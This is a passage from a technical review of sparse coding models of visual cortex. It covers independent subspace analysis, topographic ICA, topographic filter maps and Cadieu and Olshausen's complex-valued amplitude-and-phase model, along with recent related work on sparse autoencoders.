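The first two factors are the filter's input and its output. Changing a connection in proportion to their product is called Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen when the cells on both sides are active together. The third factor, g, is the derivative of log p with respect to the squared norm. It is proportional to −1/eₖ, so the whole change is proportional to −**z**sᵢ/eₖ. After each step, the algorithm restores the filters to unit length and to right angles with one another. Otherwise they could shrink towards zero or all converge on the same pattern.

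In effect, the rule turns filters towards patches that strongly excite their whole group and away from patches that excite it only a little, although its minus sign seems to push a filter away from every patch that excites it. On whitened data, the product **z**sᵢ averages to **w**ᵢ, so adding a multiple of this product stretches all the filters equally, and the rescaling step removes the stretch. The factor −1/eₖ therefore has essentially the same effect on the filters' directions as c − 1/eₖ, for any moderate constant c. If c is positive, c − 1/eₖ is positive when the group responds strongly and negative when it responds weakly.

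Suppose the two filters in a group have outputs of 3 and 4 for a patch. The norm is 5, so the sizes of their changes are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. In ordinary ICA with a penalty of |s|, each filter is its own group, so sᵢ/eₖ is the sign of the output and both filters change by the same amount. If the first output were 0.3 instead of 3, ordinary ICA would still change that filter by the same amount, but ISA would reduce its factor from 0.6 to 0.07 because the other filter accounts for nearly all of the group's response.

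Hyvärinen and Hoyer interpret the rule as Hebbian learning modulated by the output of the complex cell. A simple cell would adjust its connections using its own input and output, and the complex cell one stage above would send back a signal that scales the adjustment. As a model of learning in the brain, this account also needs a mechanism to keep the filters at right angles, which requires every filter to interact with all the others.

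### Subspaces learned from photographs

Hyvärinen and Hoyer trained the model on 50,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They subtracted the mean brightness of each patch, kept the first 160 principal components and whitened them. They then divided the 160 filters into 40 groups of four.

The learned filters resembled Gabor functions, like those from ordinary ICA. Within a group, they had nearly the same orientation and frequency, lay close together and differed considerably in phase. As the stimulus phase changed, a group's smallest response was usually at least two thirds of its largest, whereas the output of a single linear filter passes through zero. Grouping did not change the orientation tuning. When Hyvärinen and Hoyer used groups of two instead, they obtained pairs of filters nearly a quarter-cycle apart, as in the classical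 energy model.

Insensitivity to phase alone is weak evidence that the learned groups behave like complex cells because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, groups of filters with random weights would show it too. The output of any linear filter varies as a sine wave with the phase of a grating, and the sum of several squared sine waves is often fairly constant if their phases differ enough. However, a group of random filters would not prefer one orientation and one frequency. The learned groups combine this selectivity with tolerance to phase, as complex cells do.

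The difference in phase also follows partly from the constraint on the filters, because two filters with the same orientation, frequency and position can have uncorrelated outputs only if they are about a quarter-cycle apart. The grouping of filters by orientation and frequency is more informative, because the algorithm could instead have grouped filters that differ only in orientation, which would have produced responses invariant to orientation. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that phase invariance gives a better statistical model of natural images.

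All phases of a grating at one orientation and frequency lie in a plane, as in the energy model, so four filters must differ in more than phase to span a four-dimensional subspace. The learned filters also differed slightly in position, and Hyvärinen and Hoyer found that using four dimensions instead of two made the groups much more tolerant of shifts. This tolerance is limited, since a small stimulus that moves out of a group's region no longer excites the group.

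Hyvärinen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, this time evening out the contrast between patches first. With 256 dimensions and 64 groups of four, the result was similar. Filters in the same group had strongly correlated orientations but unrelated phases. Among the ten sparsest groups, some were almost insensitive to phase, while others were still somewhat selective for it. Most groups responded most strongly to high frequencies.

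They also generated images from the model by taking the norms of the groups from real patches and choosing the directions inside each group at random, as spherical symmetry allows. The synthetic patches looked much like those from ordinary ICA and were not visibly more realistic.

### Learning without a sequence of images

Hyvärinen and Hoyer took their patches from independent random locations, in no particular order. Kohonen's network had learned shift invariance only because successive patches came from nearby locations, much as they would in a slowly changing film. The ISA result shows that static images contain enough statistical information to produce phase-invariant groups, but not whether the visual system learns from this information, from movement or from both.

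Training with sequences lets the experimenter aim for a particular invariance, such as rotation, whereas ISA finds whichever groups make the norms sparsest. Kohonen's method requires someone to divide the data into episodes, which Chandrapala and Shi (2014) set out to avoid in *The generative Adaptive Subspace Self-Organizing Map*. Their later version does not need marked episodes but still relies on the order of the inputs, because it assumes that the subspace that generated one input probably generated the next one too, and that this becomes less likely as the time between inputs grows. In *Invariant feature extraction from event based stimuli* (Chandrapala and Shi, 2016), they trained 64 two-dimensional subspaces on the signals of a moving camera and again obtained filters resembling Gabor functions.

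### What the model fixes in advance

The photographs determined which filters shared a group, what shapes the filters took and what kind of invariance resulted. Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose the rest of the model's structure.

They set the group size to four, so the algorithm would have returned forty groups of four even if the images had contained independent features of two and six dimensions. The shared orientation of four filters is therefore not evidence that the underlying feature has four dimensions. They also fixed the pooling weights, so that every squared coefficient counts equally towards the norm of its group. Researchers later tested different group sizes and learned the pooling weights from images.

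The basis was complete, with as many filters as dimensions, which limits the number of features. With 160 dimensions and groups of four, forty groups have to cover all positions, orientations and frequencies in the patch. An overcomplete dictionary could have more groups, but it would need a way to choose among the many sets of coefficients that reconstruct the same patch.

Each filter belongs to exactly one group. Because orientation, frequency and position vary continuously, two very similar filters can end up in different groups. The model then treats them as independent, even if their energies are as strongly correlated as those of filters in the same group. The order of the groups is also arbitrary, because exchanging two of them leaves the likelihood unchanged. Topographic ICA addresses both limitations by placing the filters on a grid and letting the groups overlap.

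## Topographic independent component analysis

In topographic ICA (Hyvärinen et al., 2001), each coefficient on the grid has its own neighbourhood, which overlaps with those around it. Nearby coefficients can have correlated energies, while distant ones are nearly independent.

In topographic ICA, the dependencies between components influence which components the algorithm learns. One could instead run ordinary ICA and then arrange the finished components by their energy correlations. Hyvärinen and colleagues objected that images seem to contain more possible components than one dictionary can hold, perhaps infinitely many. Ordinary ICA returns an arbitrary selection that changes with the starting values, and these components may not form any clear order.

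Older methods, such as Kohonen's self-organizing map, put vectors near each other on the grid if they are close in the data space. This rule can't order ICA filters, because on whitened data the filters are orthogonal and have unit length, so every pair is √2 apart. Their energy correlations still differ from pair to pair.

### The generative model

The model produces a patch in four steps:

1. Draw a non-negative random number uₖ for each position k on the grid, independently of the others. These numbers are the variance sources.
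2. For each coefficient i, add up the sources near it, weighted by a neighbourhood function h(i, k), and turn the sum into a standard deviation with a fixed monotonic function φ: σᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i, k) uₖ).
3. Draw an independent zᵢ with mean zero and unit variance, and set sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ.
4. Add up the basis functions, each multiplied by its coefficient.

The modeller chooses h in advance. If the coefficients are arranged in a row, a simple choice is to set h(i, k) to 1 when i and k are at most m steps apart and to 0 otherwise.

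The coefficients are independent given their variances, so two coefficients can be dependent only if they share a source. As in the shared-variance example, all pairs are uncorrelated, and the covariance of two energies equals the covariance of the two variances. If φ is a square root, σᵢ² is the weighted sum of the sources. With m = 1 and sources of variance v, adjacent coefficients share two sources, so their energies have covariance 2v. The covariance is v for coefficients two steps apart and zero for those three or more steps apart.

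For other choices of φ, Hyvärinen and colleagues only conjectured that neighbouring energies are positively correlated. A standard inequality rules out a negative correlation, because the covariance of two functions cannot be negative if both rise, or both fall, with each of several independent variables.

### From hidden sources to local energies

To compute the likelihood of a patch, we have to average over all possible values of the hidden sources. Each source affects several coefficients, so the average doesn't split into separate one-dimensional integrals. With 160 coefficients, it is a single integral over 160 variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues found no closed form for it and considered that random sampling would take too much computation, so they looked for an approximation.

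They made the zᵢ Gaussian and chose φ(y) = 1/√y, mainly because it simplifies the algebra. Given the sources, the density of the coefficients is then proportional to

∏ᵢ √(Σₖ h(i, k) uₖ) × exp(−½ Σᵢ sᵢ² Σₖ h(i, k) uₖ)

Changing the order of the two sums in the exponent gives −½ Σₖ uₖEₖ, where

Eₖ = Σᵢ h(i, k) sᵢ²

is the local energy around position k. Each source now multiplies one local energy, so the exponential splits into one factor per source. Only the square roots still tie the sources together. Hyvärinen and colleagues replaced each sum under a root with a single one of its terms:

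√(Σₖ h(i, k) uₖ) ≥ √(h(i, i) uᵢ)

All the terms are non-negative, so this gives a lower bound on the likelihood. The integral now splits into one-dimensional integrals, and the approximate log-likelihood for T patches is

log L̃ = Σₜ Σₖ G(Eₖ) + T log |det W|

As in ISA, the second term is zero for orthonormal filters. G depends on the distribution of the sources. If the sources are squares of standard Gaussian variables, G(E) is −log(1 + E) plus a constant. With one coefficient per neighbourhood, this gives the penalty log(1 + s²), one of the three that Olshausen and Field tried. For the main image results, Hyvärinen and colleagues used G(E) = −α√(ε + E), the ISA penalty with a small constant ε for numerical stability.

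Choosing an inverse square root for φ reverses the role of the sources, which Hyvärinen and colleagues had introduced as sparse signals that activate a few regions of the grid. A large source now lowers the variance of nearby coefficients, so a coefficient has a high variance only if all the sources near it are small. The energies of neighbouring coefficients are still positively correlated, because the same sources suppress both.

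The bound is also loose. In a neighbourhood of nine equal sources, it keeps one ninth of the sum, which makes each root a third of its correct size. A constant factor would not matter, but the error varies with the coefficients and could move the maximum. However, the formula can also serve as a model itself, rather than as an approximation. In their earlier short paper, Hyvärinen and Hoyer defined topographic ICA directly by a function of local energies, without hidden sources.

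To see the effect of the penalty, suppose that two coefficients in a long row equal 1 and the rest are zero. The table gives the penalty for ordinary sparse coding, ISA with groups of three, and topographic ICA with neighbourhoods of three. The values in the last column are divided by 3 because each coefficient belongs to three neighbourhoods.

| Distance between the two | Sum of absolute values | ISA | Topographic ICA |
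|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 1.41 or 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 1.41 or 2 | 1.80 |
| 3 steps or more | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In topographic ICA, the penalty for two active coefficients depends only on the distance between them and is lowest for neighbours, whereas in ISA the penalty for adjacent coefficients depends on whether a group boundary falls between them. Minimising the total penalty therefore places filters that are often active together next to each other.

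### ICA and ISA as special cases

If h(i, k) is 1 for i = k and 0 otherwise, each coefficient has its own source and each local energy is a single squared coefficient. The sum of G(Eₖ) is then the log-likelihood of ordinary ICA, and the bound is exact because each sum under a root has only one term.

Topographic ICA reduces to ISA when h(i, k) is 1 if i and k belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. All members of a group then have the same variance, as in the shared-variance form of ISA, and the same local energy, which is the squared norm of the group. With groups of four, the sum counts each group's term four times, so the objective is four times that of ISA and the best filters are the same.

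The learning rule generalises in the same way. The feedback factor for a filter comes from its one group in ISA, while in topographic ICA it is a weighted sum of the factors from all the neighbourhoods the filter belongs to, with weights given by h.

### Recovering a known map

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the approximation on artificial data from the full model. They arranged 20 coefficients in a ring, used the absolute values of Gaussian variables as sources and mixed the coefficients with a random matrix. They gave the algorithm the neighbourhood function but not the mixing matrix. It recovered the coefficients up to sign, and neighbours on the original ring were also neighbours on the learned ring. Other starting values and forms of G gave much the same result, although the square root worked best.

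The width of the neighbourhood mattered more. If the algorithm used a narrower neighbourhood than the one used to generate the data, it found patches of correct order but not the whole ring. A somewhat wider neighbourhood improved convergence, which Hyvärinen and colleagues had not expected. The test covers only a favourable case, since the data followed the model and the algorithm used nearly the right neighbourhood. The bell-shaped neighbourhoods were also wide enough that any two on the ring overlapped, so no two coefficients were strictly independent.

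### Maps learned from photographs

For the image experiment, Hyvärinen and colleagues prepared the patches as for ISA, again keeping 160 dimensions. They placed the coefficients on a torus, a rectangular grid whose opposite edges are joined, so that no filter lies at a border. The neighbourhoods were squares of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions.

Both versions produced Gabor-like basis functions arranged in a clear order. Neighbours were similar in position, orientation and frequency, but had very different phases. Frequency was important in the arrangement with 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, but with 5 by 5 it had little influence compared with orientation and position, and the basis functions were longer. A cross-shaped neighbourhood of five positions was too small and gave results closer to those of ordinary ICA.

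The map's layout therefore depends partly on the modeller's choice of neighbourhood. Hyvärinen and colleagues used two dimensions because a flat map is easy to display, and left open how many dimensions natural images would need. Edge filters vary in at least four parameters (two for position, one for orientation and one for frequency), so a flat grid can't keep all similar filters next to each other.

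The energy correlations only partly matched the model. With 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, two coefficients three or more steps apart have no common source, so the model predicts their energies to be uncorrelated. In the image data, the energy covariance fell with distance but levelled off above zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues explained that image data do not follow the model exactly, and expected the remaining covariance to disappear in much larger patches. Differences in overall contrast between patches could produce it, because they affect all coefficients, however far apart.

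Hyvärinen and colleagues used a larger map to compare neighbourhoods with complex cells, because the basis functions on the small one did not change smoothly enough with position. They reduced patches of 32 by 32 pixels to 625 dimensions and used a 25 by 25 grid with 5 by 5 neighbourhoods. As the phase of a stimulus changed, the smallest local energy was usually at least half of the largest. The smallest norm, the square root of the energy, was therefore usually at least 0.71 of the largest, close to the two thirds found with ISA. The neighbourhoods also tolerated shifts better than single filters did and were about as selective for orientation.

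A second experiment used recordings of the magnetic field around a person's head as they blinked, moved their eyes and clenched their teeth. Topographic ICA arranged 20 components of these recordings in a ring. Seven components from the jaw muscles ended up side by side, and this cluster appeared in practically every run. Two components from the eyes were neighbours in many runs but not all. The heartbeat and the signal of a digital watch a metre away were also neighbours, although they are unrelated. Every component on a ring has two neighbours, so adjacency alone is not evidence of dependence. Hyvärinen and colleagues could dismiss this pair as a coincidence because it did not recur from run to run.

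### The cost in redundancy

ICA tries to remove dependence between coefficients, and topographic ICA removes about as much as ordinary ICA even though it puts dependent coefficients side by side. Hyvärinen and colleagues compared the dictionaries using negentropy, a measure of how far a distribution is from a Gaussian. For orthonormal filters on whitened data, the mutual information among all the coefficients equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. The sums for topographic ICA (with 3 by 3 neighbourhoods) and ordinary ICA differed by about 2 per cent, while those for ordinary ICA and principal component analysis differed by about 50 per cent.

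The paper is clear about the size of these differences but inconsistent about their direction. The main text reports a slight increase in redundancy, while the footnote with the figures gives topographic ICA a larger sum of negentropies, which implies less redundancy under the footnote's formula. The footnote also says that this sum increases from ICA to principal component analysis. The signs are probably reversed, since ICA looks for coefficients that are far from Gaussian, which have high negentropy. A separate estimate from 100 pairs of coefficients avoids this problem. For both kinds of ICA, the average mutual information of a pair was about 30 per cent lower than under principal component analysis, with no significant difference between the two.

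The map therefore costs little. The dependence it displays is mostly dependence that no linear transform could have removed.

### The wiring argument

The main benefit of a map for data analysis is that people can see which components belong together. For the brain, Hyvärinen and colleagues cite an argument by Durbin and Mitchison (1990) that maps can shorten nerve fibres. A complex cell that sums the squared outputs of several simple cells needs a connection from each, and these connections are shorter if the cells are close together. The same holds for other operations on related cells, such as gain control, in which cells adjust one another's sensitivity. Hyvärinen and colleagues call these arguments "quite speculative".

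The image experiment cannot explain why the cortex has a map at all, because the model has no cost for connections and the grid is there from the start. It does support the narrower claim that, if cells that are active together lie close together, the statistics of photographs are enough to produce a map in which neighbours share an orientation but not a phase. Jacobs and Jordan (1992) had tested the effect of a wiring cost more directly. According to *Beyond topography* (2025), they penalised the weights of small networks in proportion to the distance between the connected units, and adjacent units came to respond to similar inputs.

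Hyvärinen and colleagues suggested that later methods might learn the neighbourhood function from data. *Publications*, Hyvärinen's annotated list of his work, describes two steps in this direction by Sasaki and co-workers. A 2013 model orders components by linear correlations instead of energy correlations, and a 2017 method estimates the connections between components.

### Topographic feature learning

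Topographic ICA requires as many filters as dimensions. In 2009, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, removed this restriction by combining the topographic penalty with a reconstruction error:

½ ‖**x** − D**z**‖² + λ Σᵢ √(Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ²)

Here **x** is the patch, D is the dictionary and **z** is the vector of coefficients. The inner sum runs over neighbourhood i, with weights wⱼ that decrease away from its centre. One of their maps had 400 basis functions for patches of 12 by 12 pixels, arranged on a 20 by 20 torus with overlapping 6 by 6 neighbourhoods. The reconstruction error prevents the basis functions from all becoming the same, so they don't have to be orthogonal.

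They also trained an encoder to predict the coefficients in one pass, so the trained system needs no search. The encoder and the overcomplete dictionary make the method a close forerunner of the sparse autoencoders now used on activations, except that its penalty acts on neighbourhoods instead of single units.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the neighbourhood norms as image descriptors and compared them with SIFT, a standard hand-designed descriptor. When they shifted or rotated a patch, the norms generally changed less than SIFT did, although SIFT was more stable for very small shifts. The norms also changed less than the output of the same method without pooling. Recognition accuracy on photographs of about 100 object categories was close to SIFT's, at 65.5 per cent against 64.6. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 1.0 per cent, against 1.5 for SIFT. The recognition tests did not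 include the method without pooling, so they do not measure how much the topographic penalty contributed.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used a similar objective on a far larger scale. They trained a network with a billion trainable parameters on 10 million unlabelled video frames, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network had three stages, each of which applied linear filters, took the norm over overlapping 5 by 5 neighbourhoods and then normalised the local contrast. Training minimised the reconstruction error plus the sum of the norms, an objective that Le and colleagues call reconstruction topographic ICA. Each filter covered only a small region of its stage's input, so the architecture already determined much of the layout by position.

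The best single unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 linear filters scored 74.0. After Le and colleagues removed the training images in which a face detector had found a face, accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, so the unit's selectivity depended on faces in the training data. Ordinary deep autoencoders reached at most 72.3 per cent, but they lacked several of the network's components besides its overlapping groups, and Le and colleagues did not compare overlapping groups with separate ones. Removing contrast normalisation alone lowered the network's score to 78.5 per cent.

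### Topographic penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent topographic penalties mostly act on a network's own units during training. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose vision, audio and language units lie on one sheet, with a spatial loss computed in 100 randomly chosen neighbourhoods at each training step. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether such training makes an image classifier easier to interpret. Their penalty is the squared difference between the weights of adjacent units:

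α Σ ‖**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ‖²

This rule makes neighbours similar, whereas in topographic ICA neighbouring filters are at right angles and only their energies are related.

Ranka and colleagues picked the 16 units that responded most to a class, copied their activations from an image of that class into the network's run on another image, and measured how much the class score changed. Without the penalty, the effect was 1.68 times that of 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, it was 2.79 times that of random units, while accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent. The class selectivity of single units did not change.

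The link to the map is weak, though, because the 16 units hardly clustered. They were 9.9 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.6 for random units. Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and found 11 per cent fewer active features with the penalty, but more than 1,100 were still active at a time, which is far from sparse.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published dictionary for network activations that places its units on a grid and penalises their local energies. Several related methods use a different kind of neighbourhood:

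- *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) links the codes of neighbouring patches in an image.
- Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, smooth each dictionary direction over a graph of the network's neurons.
- Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, come closest, with a graph or block structure over the dictionary features themselves. They describe their penalties as equivalent to Gaussian priors, which can express linear correlations but not energy correlations between uncorrelated coefficients.

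Other researchers look for related units without a predefined neighbourhood. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) learn, during training, a matrix that mixes related units (*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*). Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) group the units of an already trained sparse autoencoder by how often they are active together (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*).

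## Complex-valued sparse coding with amplitude and phase

ISA and topographic ICA penalise the energy of a group or neighbourhood of coefficients, so the direction of the coefficients inside a group doesn't affect the penalty. For two filters a quarter-cycle apart, this direction is the phase. In *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* (2008), Cadieu and Olshausen proposed a form of sparse coding in which phase is a separate variable. Each feature has an amplitude, which measures how strongly it is present, and a phase, which specifies the version of it that is present. They trained the model on films instead of still photographs.

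### Two basis functions for each feature

The model describes pixel x of frame t as

I(x, t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t) [cos φᵢ(t) Aᵢ(x) + sin φᵢ(t) Bᵢ(x)] + noise

Feature i has two basis functions, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, which are the same for every frame. Its amplitude aᵢ is never negative. At a phase φᵢ of 0° the feature looks like Aᵢ, at 90° like Bᵢ, and at 180° like Aᵢ with light and dark exchanged. The method is called "complex-valued" because the amplitude and phase can be written as one complex number, zᵢ = aᵢ exp(jφᵢ), with magnitude aᵢ and angle φᵢ. Aᵢ and Bᵢ are then the real and imaginary parts of one complex basis function.

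If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are stripes a quarter-cycle apart, changing the phase moves the stripes. But the equation allows other pairs of patterns, and Olshausen and colleagues note that a change of phase can represent any transformation that leads from one pattern to the other.

Cadieu and Olshausen chose these coordinates because neighbouring coefficients have a circular distribution, and because Hyvärinen and co-workers had observed that, in films, an ordinary coefficient varies over time roughly as a smooth envelope multiplied by a quickly changing factor.

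### The energy function

Let r(x, t) be the difference between the film and its reconstruction. The code for a film minimises

E = (1/σ²) Σ r(x, t)² + λ Σ aᵢ(t) + Σ [aᵢ(t) − aᵢ(t−1)]²

The sums run over all pixels, features and frames. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, more heavily if the assumed noise variance σ² is small. The second term makes the amplitudes sparse, and the third makes them change slowly. No term penalises the phases, so they can change as fast as needed to reconstruct the film.

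Suppose a feature of amplitude 10 moves so that its phase advances by 30° per frame. Its two coefficients, a cos φ and a sin φ, go from (10, 0) to (8.7, 5), (5, 8.7) and (0, 10). The third term adds nothing, because it applies to the amplitude, which stays at 10. If it applied to the two coefficients instead, it would add 26.8 for every step.

In a single frame, the sparseness term is the same as the ISA penalty for groups of two, because the amplitude is the norm of the two coefficients. But ISA computes its coefficients with fixed linear filters and assumes no noise, so it needs exactly as many filters as dimensions. The complex-valued model includes a noise term, so its dictionary can be overcomplete, and the features compete to explain the same pixels. ISA also ignores the order of its patches, and Hyvärinen and Hoyer modeled a complex cell's response with the norm alone.

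### Inferring the code and learning the dictionary

Cadieu and Olshausen find the amplitudes and phases by gradient descent. For each feature, define the pattern at its current phase and the same pattern a quarter-cycle further on:

Pᵢ = cos φᵢ Aᵢ + sin φᵢ Bᵢ

Qᵢ = −sin φᵢ Aᵢ + cos φᵢ Bᵢ

Writing Pᵢ · r for the sum over pixels of Pᵢ times the residual, the downhill steps are

Δaᵢ(t) ∝ (2/σ²) Pᵢ · r − λ − 2[2aᵢ(t) − aᵢ(t−1) − aᵢ(t+1)]

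Δφᵢ(t) ∝ (2/σ²) aᵢ(t) Qᵢ · r

The amplitude grows if the residual still contains the current pattern. The sparseness penalty lowers it by a constant amount, and the last bracket pulls it towards the amplitudes in the frames before and after. The phase turns forward if the residual contains the pattern a quarter-cycle ahead, and backward if it contains the negative of that pattern.

In a single-frame example with σ² = λ = 1, one feature has two orthogonal basis functions of unit length. The frame contains the feature with strength 10 at 60°, and the search starts with amplitude 4 at 0°. The residual then has coefficients (1, 8.7) on the two basis functions. The first raises the amplitude a little, and the second turns the phase forward. The search ends at a phase of 60° and an amplitude of 9.5, which is below 10 because of the sparseness penalty. If the strength in the frame were below 0.5,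 the best amplitude would be exactly zero, so the coefficients of both basis functions would be zero.

Phase has no meaning at zero amplitude, but the search still depends on it. The phase step is proportional to the amplitude, so an absent feature keeps its last phase. If that phase is more than 90° from the one in the frame, Pᵢ · r is negative and the amplitude can't rise either. The feature then stays at zero even though including it at the right phase would reduce the error. A search over the two ordinary coefficients would not get stuck there. Weak features also have unreliable phases. Noise of standard deviation 1 in each coefficient changes the phase by about 6° at amplitude 10 and by about 30° at amplitude 2.

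After inferring the code, the algorithm moves the basis functions to reduce the remaining error:

ΔAᵢ(x) ∝ Σₜ r(x, t) aᵢ(t) cos φᵢ(t)

ΔBᵢ(x) ∝ Σₜ r(x, t) aᵢ(t) sin φᵢ(t)

It then rescales them to a fixed length and repeats both stages until the dictionary converges. The choice of which version of a feature has phase 0° is arbitrary. Rotating Aᵢ and Bᵢ among themselves and shifting all the feature's phases to match leaves the energy unchanged, as with the axes of an ISA group. Reversing the sign of Bᵢ reverses the direction in which the phase turns.

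### The prior in two coordinate systems

The sparseness term corresponds to an exponential prior on the amplitude, λ exp(−λa), with all phases equally likely. To find the density of the two coefficients u = a cos φ and v = a sin φ, consider the thin ring between radius a and a + da. It has area 2πa da, and the probability λ exp(−λa) da is spread evenly over it. Dividing gives

p(u, v) = λ exp(−λa) / (2πa)

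This density is infinite at the origin. The ISA density for a group of two is proportional to exp(−λa), without the a in the denominator. Both densities use the penalty λa, but they give the amplitude different distributions. Under the exponential prior, the amplitude is less than a tenth of its mean 9.5 per cent of the time, and the energies of the two coefficients have a correlation of 1/4. Under the ISA density, these figures are 1.8 per cent and 1/6.

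Gradient descent on E looks for the most probable code, the one with the highest probability density. Which code that is depends on whether we measure density per unit of amplitude and phase or per unit of area in the plane of coefficients. The table gives the most probable amplitude in the single-frame example, for a feature of strength 10 and for an empty frame.

| Prior | Coordinates | Strength 10 | Empty frame |
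|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential amplitude | Amplitude and phase | 9.5 | 0 |
| Exponential amplitude | Two coefficients | 0 | 0 |
| ISA density | Two coefficients | 9.5 | 0 |
| ISA density | Amplitude and phase | 9.55 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the density is infinite at the origin, so its maximum is there for every frame, even when the feature is clearly present. Almost no probability lies near the origin, however, and the density has another peak at 9.45, which is the sensible answer. In the last row, the maximum of the ISA density indicates a feature in an empty frame, because an amplitude of exactly zero has zero density in these coordinates.

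Cadieu and Olshausen's procedure corresponds to the first row, which agrees with the third. We therefore can't use a code found this way to determine whether real amplitudes follow the exponential prior or the ISA density. It is safer to treat E as a reconstruction error with penalties than as a fitted probability model. Averaging over all codes, weighted by their probability, would avoid the dependence on coordinates but require more computation.

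### Pairs learned from films

The training films, from a collection by Hans van Hateren, showed animals moving in grassland along rivers and streams, with camera motion and objects passing in front of one another. Cadieu and Olshausen whitened the frames in space but not in time, and trained 400 complex basis functions on patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Each complex function has a real and an imaginary part, so this amounts to 800 real-valued basis functions for 400 pixels.

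Starting from random values, the basis functions became localised striped patterns, with the two members of each pair roughly a quarter-cycle apart. The pairs covered the range of positions, orientations and frequencies fairly evenly, and several training runs gave similar results. The energy function does not require the quarter-cycle difference, which Olshausen and colleagues attribute to the penalties on the amplitudes.

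Suppose that Aᵢ and Bᵢ are gratings 45° apart in phase. They can still represent a moving grating of contrast 1, but the amplitude has to swing between 0.77 and 1.85 as the grating moves, with a mean of 1.36. If they are 90° apart, the amplitude stays at 1. The slowness penalty favours the 90° pair because its amplitude is steady, and the sparseness penalty favours it because its mean amplitude is lower. Sparseness can therefore produce such pairs even without films, as Hyvärinen and Hoyer had found with groups of two.

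When Olshausen and colleagues encoded a sequence of 96 frames, the amplitudes were sparse but stayed active for many frames, while the two coefficients underlying each amplitude rose and fell. During motion, the phases of active features increased or decreased steadily. The power spectra confirmed that the amplitudes changed more slowly than the coefficients.

Films also seem to limit the variety of features. Ordinary dictionaries trained on photographs developed round spots, long ridges and extended gratings when they were highly overcomplete or very sparse. Complex dictionaries trained on films still consisted of striped patches even at four times overcomplete. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that the other shapes may not give smooth codes for moving images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of films, because the richest ordinary dictionary was also ten times overcomplete and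 used single coefficients.

### Motion as a sum of phase changes

Each phase describes the movement of one feature. To describe movement in general, Cadieu and Olshausen added a second layer that models how phases change together:

φᵢ(t) − φᵢ(t−1) = Σₖ Dᵢₖ wₖ(t) + noise

The model applies sparse coding again, this time to phase changes instead of pixels. Each of the 100 components k is a fixed pattern of phase changes, with one weight Dᵢₖ for each feature. The coefficient wₖ(t) measures how much of that pattern occurs between two frames.

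A linear model works here because a shift changes each phase in proportion to the distance. For two gratings whose stripes repeat every 20 and every 10 pixels, a shift of one pixel changes the phases by 18° and 36°, and a shift of two pixels changes them by 36° and 72°. One component with weights 18 and 36 can therefore represent every such shift, with the distance as its coefficient. The phase changes from horizontal and vertical shifts add, so two components cover all directions. A fixed pattern of changes in the ordinary coefficients could not do this, because the change in cos φ depends on φ.

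The second layer adds the following terms to the energy:

E₂ = −κ Σ cos(φᵢ(t) − φᵢ(t−1) − Σₖ Dᵢₖwₖ(t)) + β Σ log(1 + wₖ(t)²/s²)

The cosine treats an error of 350° as an error of −10°, since they are the same angle. The first sum leaves out features with zero amplitude, whose phase changes are meaningless. The second sum keeps the coefficients wₖ sparse, and s sets their scale.

Cadieu and Olshausen first trained the features alone, then the components on the phases already found, and finally both layers together. To see what a component represented, they switched it on and applied its phase changes to four different patches. One component moved the whole patch diagonally, one moved only the lower part up or down, one stretched and squeezed the patch horizontally, and one warped the upper part. Each produced much the same movement whatever the patch contained. They had not yet measured how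 common each type was and could not interpret some components.

A few components probably came from films with too few frames per second. If stripes repeat every four pixels and move three pixels between frames, the phase advances by 270°, which looks the same as moving one pixel backwards.

The second layer also influences the first. When a straight edge is seen through a small window, only its movement at right angles to the edge is visible, so a single phase leaves the direction of motion ambiguous. The components combine evidence from many features, and the cosine term then pulls each phase towards the shared movement. Olshausen and colleagues plot six features over 50 frames and show that phases which had moved erratically became much steadier.

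Cadieu and Olshausen extended the model in *Learning Intermediate-Level Representations of Form and Motion from Natural Movies* (2012). The code Cadieu published with the article learns the complex basis functions, then the phase components, and then a separate set of amplitude components. The amplitude components describe larger forms such as long contours and the borders between textures.

### Discarding or keeping the phase

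The energy model of a complex cell discards phase. This can help recognition, because an object is still the same object after it moves slightly. Slapik (2026) found that simulated complex cells turn visual information into a low-dimensional code in which objects are easier to separate.

However, we can't rebuild an image from amplitudes alone, because they don't encode where the edges lie. Cadieu and Olshausen also object to extracting form and motion independently, because that leaves unspecified which form made which movement. In their model, the amplitude is invariant and the phase keeps the information that the invariance removes. *Predictive and Invariant Representations via Motion and Form Factorization in Natural Scenes* (Yun, 2025) similarly uses separate variables for form and motion, which it multiplies to produce the image.

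Phase also carries information about form in still images. At a sharp edge, stripes of different widths line up, so their phases are related. *A model of V1 complex cells based on factorizing amplitude and phase* (Chuang and Olshausen, 2025) adapts the 2012 model to study these relations, which the energy model discards.

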